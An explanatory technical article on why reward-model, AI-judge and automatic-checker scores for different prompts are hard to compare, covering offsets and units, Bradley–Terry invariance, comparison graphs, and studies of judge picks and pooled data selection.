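# Putting reward scores from different prompts and task families on a common scale

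## What a reward score is and what a common scale would mean

A reward score is a number that represents the quality of a language model's response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train models, pick the best of several answers and filter training data. If two answers respond to the same prompt, the one with the higher score should be better. Scores from different prompts are harder to compare. A 0.7 for a proof and a 0.7 for a birthday poem may represent different levels of quality, just as 70 marks in a hard exam and 70 marks in an easy one do. Specialists in educational testing have methods, called equating and linking, for putting marks from different tests on a common scale. Whether those methods also work for reward scores depends first on what a common scale would mean.

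### Where the scores come from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and each run draws one response from that distribution, so the response can vary between runs. In reinforcement learning, *policy* means this distribution, and also the model being trained or tested.

The scores come from three kinds of source, all described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). A *reward model* is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response together. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which annotators mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes that response's score above the other's. An *AI judge* is a general language model given written grading instructions that returns either a grade, say from 1 to 10, or a verdict on which of two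 responses is better. An *automatic checker* is a program that runs unit tests on code or compares a final answer with the known solution.

Even checkers for a single subject can produce very different scores. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one checker that checked only the final answer, one that also had format requirements, and one that gave partial credit. To compare results across these rewards and a process reward model, which grades the steps of a solution, they had to rescale each kind of reward by its minimum and maximum.

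Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the policy. The policy produces responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward source scores them. The training algorithm then subtracts a baseline from each score, such as the average score of the responses to the same prompt, to get the *advantage*. The algorithm makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a larger adjustment the further the advantage is from zero. Over many rounds, the policy shifts towards responses with a higher average reward, usually under a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

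### Offset, unit and shape

In a hypothetical example, prompts A and B have four responses each, and we know the true quality of every response on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Quality on A | Reward on A | Quality on B | Reward on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Response 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Response 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Response 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

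The rewards on the two prompts are identical and rank the responses correctly within each prompt, but the responses' qualities differ greatly between prompts. The reward equals quality minus 0.2 on prompt A and half the quality plus 0.45 on prompt B.

One difference here is the *offset*, the amount added to every score on a prompt, which is −0.2 on A and +0.45 on B. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) write the reward for response y to prompt x as r(x, y), and a shift in the offset as an extra term c(x), which depends only on the prompt. Such a shift changes the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so their order and the gaps between them stay the same.

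The *unit*, which is the amount of quality that one point of reward represents, also differs. It is 1 on A and 2 on B. The best response scores 0.1 points higher than the next best on both prompts, but the difference in quality is 0.1 on A and 0.2 on B.

An offset and a unit fully describe the relation between quality and score only if it is a straight line. Often it is a curve, and the curve's shape can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports tests in which AI judges nearly always gave the preferred response of a pair a high grade, often above 8 out of 10, and the rejected one only a slightly lower grade, so ties were common. Such grading squeezes much of the variation in quality into a narrow band at the top of the scale. A pass-or-fail checker is the extreme case because its curve is a step, with a score of 0 below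 the pass mark and 1 above it. If one coding prompt has lenient tests and another has strict tests, their steps occur at different levels of quality, and work that earns a 1 on the lenient prompt may earn a 0 on the strict one.

A nonlinear distortion of the scores does less harm when it is the same on every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that applying one strictly increasing transformation to all the scores leaves every selection by rank unchanged. Selection goes wrong when the distortion differs between prompts.

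Selecting responses by raw reward across prompts can work poorly even when reward is a linear function of quality within each prompt. Suppose a developer wants to keep the best four of the eight responses as training data and selects them by raw reward. The developer keeps the two responses with a reward of 0.7 and picks two of the four with 0.6 at random. The expected mean quality of the kept set is (0.9 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.55) / 4 = 0.625. The best four responses are the four on A, with a mean quality of 0.8, while picking four of the eight at random would give an expected mean of 0.55. Selecting by raw reward therefore achieves only 30% of the possible improvement over random selection, even though the rewards rank the responses correctly within each prompt.

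### Order and distance

What a score can tell us also depends on whether its scale gives only the order of results or also the distances between them. An *ordinal* scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives only the order. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts anywhere on the scale, though the zero is arbitrary. Averages make sense on an interval scale but are unreliable on an ordinal one, because changing the numbers while keeping their order can reverse which of two averages is higher. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that leaderboards routinely average ordinal scores anyway, and warns that this systematically inverts estimated effects and that more data cannot correct the error.

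One option is to keep only the order of the scores. One analysis in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, converts each reward model's scores into ranks within each prompt before averaging, because different reward models score in very different numerical ranges. Ranking removes differences in offset, unit and shape, but it also makes a tiny gap between adjacent scores count as much as a large one.

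*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' reactions to a chatbot's answers into four levels of satisfaction and trains a reward model with a method that uses the order of the levels without assuming equal steps between them. However, the model's score is the expected level, with the levels numbered 1 to 4, so the score still treats the steps as equal.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that the distances between scores matter in practice whenever a model can improve on one prompt while getting worse on another. In their illustration, one model beats its rival on two prompts out of three through small improvements worth 0.2 each, while the rival avoids a dangerous medical error on the third, which is worth 100. Judgments of only which response is better give the first model two wins to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method restricted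 to such judgments can always find the most preferred model. They therefore asked annotators how much they would pay to go from the worse response to the better one, and collected over 25,000 of these valuations. Money supplies a common unit, at least if a dollar means much the same to everyone, but the valuations leave the offset for each prompt undetermined, because each one concerns the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and a constant added to both scores cancels out.

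### Absolute quality and standing relative to difficulty

Even if we could correct every offset, unit and shape, we would still have to decide what equal scores should mean. People who ask for comparable rewards may want either of two things.

On an *absolute-quality scale*, equal scores mean equally good responses, whatever the prompt. In the example, adding 0.2 to each reward on A, and doubling each reward on B and then subtracting 0.9, produces this scale. A *difficulty-adjusted scale* gives equal scores to responses with equal standing relative to what some reference group achieves on the prompt. The reference group could be a fixed model that has answered every prompt many times. If the four responses to each prompt in the table are typical of such a model, the best response on B stands as high relative to the other responses on B as the best response on A does relative to the others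 on A. The raw rewards then need no correction for this scale, even though they are misleading about absolute quality.

The two scales differ most on a prompt where every response is bad. Suppose a prompt C has four responses of quality 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0. The absolute scale puts all four near the bottom, and a developer using it will keep none of them. The difficulty-adjusted scale, with these responses as the reference group, gives the best of them the same score as the best response on A, so a developer can't tell from the adjusted scores that all four are bad.

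Prompts like C occur in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, with six generated responses to each, and all six responses failed on 54 of the prompts. Comparing two such responses cannot show that both are bad. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) studies systems that generate N responses and return the one with the highest reward. When none is acceptable, such a system returns the least bad one, and in the paper's experiments the number of unacceptable responses returned this way more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32.

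Rho and Lee's remedy is to let annotators reject all the responses offered. In a reward model trained on these choices, zero marks the point above which annotators consider a response better than none. This is an improvement over a reward with an arbitrary offset, but it doesn't measure absolute quality. Rho and Lee assume that the threshold for an acceptable response depends on the prompt, and that people demand more of an answer to a factual question than of a creative piece. A positive score therefore means "good enough for this prompt", and responses to different prompts may differ a good deal in quality even if they both score zero.

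A direct test of absolute quality must not depend on comparing responses to the same prompt. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), experts picked 100 good and 100 poor prompt-response pairs, and a reward model with a range from 1 to 9 generally scored the good ones above 5 and the poor ones below. This is encouraging evidence that the model can tell the extremes apart, but it doesn't establish whether a 6 on one prompt means the same quality as a 6 on another.

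The absolute and difficulty-adjusted scales suit different purposes, and neither is more correct. If we test the same fixed model once on A alone and once on B alone, its mean quality on a perfect absolute scale is 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, although the model has not changed. Measuring a model's ability from tests on different prompts therefore requires adjusting for difficulty, but the adjustment should be left out when judging whether the model's answers are fit to use.

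### Which decisions need a common scale

Many everyday uses of reward scores don't involve comparing scores across prompts, so they don't need a common scale. The table lists the main cases, assuming that a better response to the same prompt always gets a higher reward.

| Decision | Only offsets differ between prompts | Units or shapes differ too |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best response to one prompt | safe | safe |
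| Count the prompts on which one policy beats another | safe | safe |
| Compare two policies by their average difference on the same prompts | safe | can go wrong |
| Compare averages over different prompts | can go wrong | can go wrong |
| Keep the top share of a pooled dataset | can go wrong | can go wrong |
| Accept every response above one threshold | can go wrong | can go wrong |

Lambert compares selecting responses within each prompt with selecting them from a pool, using an example of five prompts with four responses each. The first method takes the top response to each prompt. The second takes the five highest scores overall, which include two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best score is 0.6. Adding 0.2 to every score on the fifth prompt would bring its best response into the overall selection without changing the selection within prompts.

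The same problem affects thresholds. Peng and colleagues want scores that are comparable across prompts partly so that an operator can set a single cut-off and block unacceptable responses in any context. In the example of A and B, a cut-off of 0.55 passes three responses to each prompt. It passes the two responses to B with a quality of 0.3 but blocks the weakest response to A, which has a quality of 0.7 and is better than any response to B.

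Comparing two policies on the same prompts is safer because each prompt's offset enters both averages and cancels, but differences in unit between prompts remain. Suppose one policy gives the best response on A and the worst on B, and another does the reverse. Both have an average reward of 0.6, but their average qualities are 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. This is because the best and worst responses differ in quality by 0.2 on A and 0.4 on B, while their rewards differ by 0.2 on both prompts. Counting wins would avoid the question of units, but it would also give a tie, since each policy wins on one prompt.

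## Why comparisons within a prompt leave the scale undetermined

Most reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. These comparisons don't determine the prompt's offset. They do determine a unit, but it depends on how much annotators agree, which can vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it gives the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ as

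P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the annotated pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. A pair costs 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

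Now shift each prompt's offset by any amount c(x). The gap between the two responses becomes

r(x, y_w) + c(x) − r(x, y_l) − c(x) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l),

which is the old gap. The preference probabilities and the loss depend on the scores only through this gap, so neither changes. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, stays the same too. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives this proof and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. We could add 5 to every score on a poem and subtract 100 from every score on a proof, and no set of same-prompt comparisons, however large, would count against the new scores.

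Longer rankings don't determine the offset either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, extends the proof to rankings of any length. In the ranking model, the probability that a response takes the next place is e^r for that response divided by the sum of e^r over all the responses still unplaced. Adding c(x) to every reward multiplies both numerator and denominator by e^c(x), which cancels. The paper also proves that the shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged under the usual training objective, so developers can often leave the offsets arbitrary.

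### How a trained network ends up with an offset

A trained reward model still gives definite scores, with offsets that the comparisons don't determine. Suppose its last layer computes a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. The loss on a pair changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the feature's values for the two responses. If a feature only marks the prompt as mathematical, it has the same value for both responses, so the loss doesn't update its weight. The weight stays near its random starting value, or shrinks if the developer penalizes large weights. Either way, it adds the same amount to every score on a mathematical prompt. Training also changes the features, which moves the offsets as a side effect of fitting the gaps between scores. Two training runs can therefore agree on every pair and still have different offsets.

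In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined several reward models into an ensemble. Taking the lowest or the median of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own offset c(x). They added a small penalty to the loss, proportional to (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This gives all the models the same convention for the offset. But it centers a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones on the same point, so the scores are no better as a measure of absolute quality.

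### The unit depends on how decisive the raters are

Comparisons within a prompt constrain the size of the gaps between scores, but not the offset. If 88% of annotators prefer one response to another, the model should score it about 2 points higher, though it is hard to say what those points mean.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, write the preference probability as σ((u₁ − u₂)/s), where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two options and s is the amount of noise in people's choices. Doubling both the values and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons determine only the ratio of value to noise. Researchers usually set s to 1 everywhere. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that for reward models this means each annotator judges the value of a response plus a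 personal bias, and the difference between the biases for two responses has the same distribution on every prompt.

If the noise varies between prompts, it changes the score gaps the model learns. Two responses to a factual question might differ in quality by as much as two poems do. If annotators choose the better factual answer 90% of the time, the implied score gap is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If they choose the better poem only 60% of the time, the implied gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, less than a fifth as large. Hiring more annotators would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't move it towards 90%. The gap can also be too large, as when everybody notices a trivial flaw.

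A 60–40 split may mean that the poems are close in quality if it reflects a difference in taste, but not if it reflects haste or a lack of expertise. Zhao lists ambiguity, fatigue, expertise and disagreement about values among the things that affect preference labels. The comparisons alone can't separate these influences, because careful raters judging a small difference in quality can produce the same split as careless raters judging a large one.

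### Comparisons as a graph

The comparison data can be drawn as a graph in which each node is a prompt-response pair and an edge joins two nodes if annotators have compared them. When annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, no edge connects one prompt's responses to another's.

*ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) gives the classical result that comparisons identify the scores, up to one constant shared by all of them, if and only if the comparison graph is connected. If the graph splits into separate components, each component has its own free constant, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that no amount of data can then rank items from different components.

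Reward-model data are an extreme case. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public arena in which people compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. If such a dataset has 40,000 pairs, each on its own prompt, its comparison graph has 40,000 disconnected components of two nodes each.

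One comparison between responses to different prompts connects two separate groups of responses, so 39,999 well-placed comparisons would connect the whole dataset. But a connected graph is not enough for a usable estimate. Han and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 theorem that the best-fitting scores are finite and unique only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other response. Suppose annotators compare a response to prompt A with a response to prompt B only once, and the response to A wins. With no win in the other direction, raising all of A's scores always improves the fit, so the best estimate of the offset between the prompts is infinite.

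The number of comparisons between islands also limits precision. Han and colleagues treat the graph as an electrical network in which each edge's conductance is proportional to its number of comparisons. The main error term for an estimated score difference grows with the square root of the effective resistance between the two nodes. Parallel routes lower the resistance, while links in a chain add to it. If a single edge connects A and B, all of that edge's noise goes into the estimated offset. With 25 comparisons on that edge, split 15 to 10, the estimated gap is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.41, so even its sign is uncertain. With 400 comparisons split in the same proportion, the standard error falls to 0.10. Their error bound also includes a term that grows when the whole graph is poorly connected, so joining islands by single edges is a weak design even if each edge has many comparisons.

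This argument lets each response's score vary independently, but a reward model computes all scores with shared weights. Li and Xu prove that shared weights can determine the offsets even when the graph is disconnected. In one of their examples, an option with features (x₁, x₂) has the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. One disconnected group contains the options (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons within the first group determine w₁ + w₂, and those within the second determine w₁ − w₂. If these are 3 and 1, then w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and the four options score 0, 3, 1 and 2 on a common scale.

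However, this works only because no feature depends on the island alone. If we add a third feature that equals 1 on the first island and 0 on the second, its weight cancels out of every comparison, so the offset is undetermined again. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, likewise describes identifiability as depending on both the features and the graph. A language model reads the prompt and can represent its topic and difficulty, so any common scale it finds from same-prompt data depends on an assumption about how features carry over between prompts, which the comparisons can't test.

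### Comparisons across prompts

The direct remedy is to ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues propose this, mainly to make the labels more accurate. They assume that an annotator picks the better of two responses with probability σ(β × gap), where gap is the absolute difference in value and β measures the annotator's skill, so pairs with wider gaps are labeled correctly more often. If the values of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and β is 1, annotators label about 67.5% of randomly drawn same-prompt pairs correctly.

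Two responses to different prompts can also differ in value because the prompts have different averages. Suppose the averages of two prompts are 2 points apart. The expected gap between two responses is then 1.13 within a prompt and 2.10 across the two prompts, and the share of correct labels rises to about 84% for the cross-prompt pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt pairs are labeled at least as accurately on average as same-prompt pairs if the values on each prompt follow the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution, up to location and spread, and if labeling accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

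The proof assumes that values are comparable between prompts and that β is the same for same-prompt and cross-prompt pairs. The second assumption is doubtful for human raters, because it is easier to say which of two proofs is better than whether a proof is better than a birthday poem. If β were only a third as large for cross-prompt pairs, about 66% of their labels in the example would be correct, slightly less than for same-prompt pairs.

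Their experiments leave this question open because the annotators were existing reward models, which give every response a number and so can always compare a proof with a poem. With 40,000 labels, six base models and two datasets, cross-prompt training produced better reward models than same-prompt training. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst. They tested each reward model by having it select among responses to the same prompt. The results show that cross-prompt labels can train a model to rank responses within a prompt, but they provide no direct evidence of a common scale, because offsets don't affect such a test.

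*Reviving The Classics* (2025) examines when comparing responses across prompts should work. If two prompts differ by one word and mean the same thing, their responses should be comparable. If the reward changes abruptly from prompt to prompt, annotations on one prompt may be of little use for another. This suggests comparing responses to similar prompts and linking distant prompts through a chain of these comparisons, but errors accumulate along the chain. If a chain has 100 links with independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.2, the offset between its ends has a standard error of 2.

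When raters compare responses to different prompts, their judgments fix the offset between those prompts, so the instructions they receive matter a great deal. Asked "Which response is better?", one rater may prefer a flawless answer to an easy question, while another may prefer a decent attempt at a hard one. The first rater is using an absolute scale and the second a difficulty-adjusted one. If a dataset mixes the two, the resulting offsets match neither scale.

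### Ratings of single responses

Another remedy is to have people rate each response on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 5, and train the reward model to predict the rating. The usual loss is the squared difference between score and rating. Adding c(x) to the scores now changes the loss, and the best choice of c(x) makes the average score on the prompt equal the average rating. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as annotations of toxicity or factual accuracy, don't have the free constant.

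Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide evidence that training a reward model on targets with correct mean ratings helps it select responses across prompts. They compared otherwise matched training runs on two sets of ratings, with two sizes of model, and the models trained with correct means made better selections when keeping 30% of the responses. On one set, HelpSteer, the model with the highest accuracy within prompts selected lower-rated responses than the model trained with correct means. Choosing a reward model by its pairwise accuracy can therefore favor the wrong one for filtering a dataset.

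These results treat the ratings as the measure of quality, so they can't show whether raters apply one standard to all prompts. Suppose programmers rate all the code and writers rate all the essays, and the programmers are one point stricter. The model will learn a one-point offset between code and essays, and held-out ratings from the same people will contain the same offset. If the same raters worked on a random mixture of code and essays, their strictness would affect both about equally. Even then, a single rater may expect more of a factual answer than of a poem, as Rho and Lee assume. Written criteria shared between prompts might reduce this difference.

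### User satisfaction

WildReward learns from users' reactions instead of hired raters' grades. Peng and colleagues had a language model infer from a user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous response. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive, so the researchers also counted interested follow-up questions as positive and discarded the cases that remained unclear. This left 186,000 responses, graded from explicit rejection (level 1) to explicit satisfaction (level 4).

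The reward model estimates three probabilities for each response, namely that the user's satisfaction y is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Its loss is

−Σₖ [1(y > k) log P(y > k) + (1 − 1(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k))], for k = 1, 2, 3,

where 1(y > k) equals 1 if the user's level is above k and 0 otherwise. The final score, the expected level, is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. What fixes the offset here is that the boundaries between levels are the same for all prompts. Raising every score on a prompt would mean predicting more satisfied users than there are, and the loss would go up.

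Peng and colleagues tested whether scores are comparable between prompts by computing the ROC-AUC on 948 held-out responses labeled positive or negative. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive response scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Because the two responses usually come from different conversations, offsets between prompts affect this measure, though they don't affect pairwise accuracy. WildReward had a significantly higher ROC-AUC than several conventional reward models trained on preference pairs. The paper also reports a calibration error of 2.76%, against 8.81% for one conventional model, but that error is measured on score gaps between two responses to the same prompt, where the offset cancels.

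The ROC-AUC result is the most direct evidence so far that a different training signal can improve comparability, but the test favors WildReward in two ways. The test labels come from the same kind of users and the same labeling method as the training data. A model can also raise its ROC-AUC by predicting which prompts attract complaints. If people who ask for code complain more often than people who ask for stories, giving all code lower scores can improve the result, even if the code is just as good. Two of the researchers checked the data by hand and removed complaints that seemed to reflect personal preference, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

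Users don't judge all prompts by the same standard. They often react angrily when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such reactions. Without this correction, the smaller version of WildReward was 28.5% accurate on test pairs where refusing was right, down from 90.4%. A bias confined to one kind of prompt can therefore change the reward a lot even when it affects only a tiny share of the data.

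### Automatic checkers

Automatic checkers avoid the free constant because they score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Adding 5 to the scores on one prompt would break that rule. Automatic checkers also don't rely on raters, whose mood or expertise could vary.

Scores from automated tests are reproducible, but a pass on lenient tests means less than a pass on strict ones. Suppose two prompts ask for programs that sort a list. One test suite tries a single list of three different numbers, while the other also tries empty lists, repeated numbers and a list of a million items with a time limit. A program that drops repeated numbers passes the first suite and fails the second. Giving credit for the share of tests passed doesn't solve this, because passing eight out of ten easy tests means less than passing eight out of ten hard ones. Answer checkers have a similar weakness. Random guessing passes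 a quarter of the time on a question with four options, and almost never on a question whose answer is a six-digit number.

Checkers come closest to a common scale when they verify everything that matters. If a proof checker accepts two proofs, both are valid, and their equal scores are right on an absolute scale of correctness. But one theorem may be a textbook exercise and the other a problem that few mathematicians could solve. A difficulty-adjusted scale would then have to score the two proofs differently, and the checker's passes don't show how hard either theorem was.

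## Are score differences between prompts information or error?

Training on same-prompt comparisons does not determine a reward model's offset for each prompt, but the trained model still has one. If its scores average 0.8 on one prompt and 0.4 on another, the first prompt may have received better responses, or the gap may be arbitrary. Researchers can check by comparing the scores with an external measure of quality, such as human ratings, provided they separate differences between prompts from differences within them.

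### Splitting the variance

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, writes the score of response i to prompt x as the sum of two parts:

S(x, i) = m(x) + d(x, i),

where m(x) is the mean score on the prompt and d(x, i) is the response's deviation from that mean. If every prompt has the same number of responses, the variance of all the scores equals the variance of the means plus the variance of the deviations. The *between-prompt share* is the fraction of the total that comes from the means.

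In the earlier example, the mean quality was 0.8 on prompt A and 0.3 on prompt B. The variance of these means is 0.0625 and the variance of the deviations from them is 0.0125, so the between-prompt share of the variance in quality is 0.0625/0.075, or 83%. The rewards were identical on the two prompts, so their between-prompt share is zero.

A single correlation between score and quality over all responses mixes the two parts. If b_S and b_Q are the between-prompt shares of score and quality, the correlation is

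r = √(b_S b_Q) × r_between + √((1 − b_S)(1 − b_Q)) × r_within,

where r_between is the correlation between the prompt means and r_within is the correlation between the deviations. The table compares the rewards from the example with a score that simply gives every response its prompt's mean quality. The last two columns show how much of the possible improvement over random choice each score achieves.

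| Score | Correlation with quality | Choosing the best response to each prompt | Keeping the best four of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the example | 0.39 | 100% | 30% |
| Each prompt's mean quality | 0.91 | 0% | 100% |

The score with the higher correlation is ideal for selecting from the pool but useless for choosing between responses to one prompt. Landesberg proves more generally that a score with any overall correlation between 0 and 1 can have any degree of success at choosing within prompts.

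### A judge that picks poorly within prompts

Landesberg tested how much this matters on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare language models. Each prompt had four responses, three from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger Llama model, so many of the responses were similar in quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these grades with the dataset's reference scores, which are also only a proxy for quality.

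The correlation between the judge's grades and the reference scores was 0.47 over all responses, but only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the response with the highest grade achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have. Landesberg calls this percentage the *recovery*. The judge's pick was the best response on 31.6% of the prompts, compared with 25% expected from random picks.

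Most of the agreement came from the prompt means. The between-prompt share of variance was 74% for the judge's grades and 81% for the reference scores. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.53 between the prompt means, and the between-prompt term contributes 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47. With the same prompt means, a judge that could not rank responses within a prompt would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and a judge with perfect within-prompt correlation would reach only 0.63.

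Ties made the picks worse. The judge used only about 20 different grades and gave equal grades to 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied in 16.1%. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two responses shared the top grade 99% of the time, so the final pick was usually random. When the grades differed, the better response had the higher grade in 67.6% of pairs.

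The judge could often tell tied responses apart when given both at once. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which response was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. These percentages are for choosing between two responses, and 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response inflate them. Where separate grades had tied but the reference scores had not, direct comparison picked the better response 78.5% of the time. However, when Landesberg compared all six pairs among four responses, recovery was lower than with separate grades, falling from 26% to 12% with a smaller judge on 100 prompts and from 80% to 69% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

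Landesberg also found a gap between overall and within-prompt correlation for five other judges. The best, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and a recovery of 69%. The worst, a Llama model, had correlations of 0.31 overall and 0.23 within prompts, and a recovery of 19%. Overall correlation ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did. It can therefore be a reasonable guide to which of several judges is best on a fixed set of responses, even though it overstates how well each judge picks responses.

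The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations depends on the responses as well as the judge. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, differences between prompts accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. This gap was smaller than on the Arena prompts, but recovery was still only 30%.

### Selecting from a pool

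*Poolwise*, by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, examines a decision in which score differences between prompts do matter. Their protocol pools the responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed share with the highest scores, and measures the mean human rating of the kept set. It reports accuracy within prompts separately. The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that annotators rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four responses, and the researchers kept 30% of the pool, or 454 responses.

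To find out whether the prompt-level part of the scores was useful, they removed it. For each prompt, they generated 12 reference responses with two small language models, scored them with the same reward model, and subtracted their mean score from the score of every rated response. This centering leaves the order within each prompt unchanged, so it can affect the kept set only by changing how many responses are kept from each prompt.

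Centering made the selection worse for all six main reward models. Random selection would give a mean rating of 2.83, raw scores gave 3.20 to 3.33, and sorting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. The table shows how the kept set changed after centering.

| Reward model | Share of kept set replaced | Mean rating of responses added | Mean rating of responses removed | Change in mean rating |
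|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| URM-8B | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The change in the kept set's average rating equals the share of responses replaced times the average rating of the added responses minus that of the removed ones. For the first model this is 0.5 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33, a loss of about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. Centering moved places in the kept set from prompts with good responses to prompts with poor ones. The third of prompts with the best-rated responses lost between 29 and 102 of the 454 places, depending on the model.

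Three other models also showed this loss. Two were commercial AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which lost 0.10 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5, which lost 0.22. The third, WildReward, which Peng and colleagues trained to give comparable scores across prompts, lost 0.17.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the test with two other measures of quality. On prompts with instructions that a program can check, centering lowered the share of kept responses that followed every instruction by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On RoSE, a dataset of news summaries, the measure was the share of key facts that a summary covers. Centering lowered it for five models, though one of these drops was within the margin of error. For the sixth, ArmoRM, it rose by 0.003, which is indistinguishable from no change.

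The size of the loss also depends on the reference policy, the model that writes the reference responses. For Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, the loss from centering was 0.35 points with six references from a Qwen model, 0.25 with six from a Llama model and 0.21 with six from a Phi model. So a centered score depends partly on which model wrote the references.

### Why both results hold

Landesberg's results and *Poolwise* don't conflict, because they concern different decisions. The 74% of variance between prompts couldn't affect best-of-four picks, because these don't depend on prompt offsets. In *Poolwise*, the 454 places are filled from a single pool of responses to different prompts, so the prompt means affect which responses are selected.

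The same judge can therefore be poor at one task and decent at the other. If GPT-5's grades and the reference scores were normally distributed, keeping the pooled responses with the highest grades would achieve 47% of the possible improvement, because that fraction would equal the overall correlation. The real distributions have many ties, so this estimate is rough, but it is more than twice the 21% that the judge achieved within prompts.

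What counts as success also depends on the use. The ratings in *Poolwise* measure absolute quality, while centering against a reference policy adjusts for difficulty, so centering should lower the mean rating somewhat whenever prompts differ in the quality of their responses. That drop would not show that centering had failed for a developer who wants responses that are unusually good for their prompt.

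### Training on the correct prompt means

Centering tests the information already in a reward model. The matched training runs mentioned earlier tested whether training can add more. For these runs, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separated the squared-error loss into two terms. For the responses to one prompt, the mean squared difference between reward and rating equals

variance of the errors within the prompt + (mean reward − mean rating)².

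If two responses have ratings of 4 and 3 and rewards of 2.5 and 1.5, both errors are −1.5. The first term is zero because the rewards differ by the same amount as the ratings, and the second is 2.25 because the mean reward is 1.5 too low.

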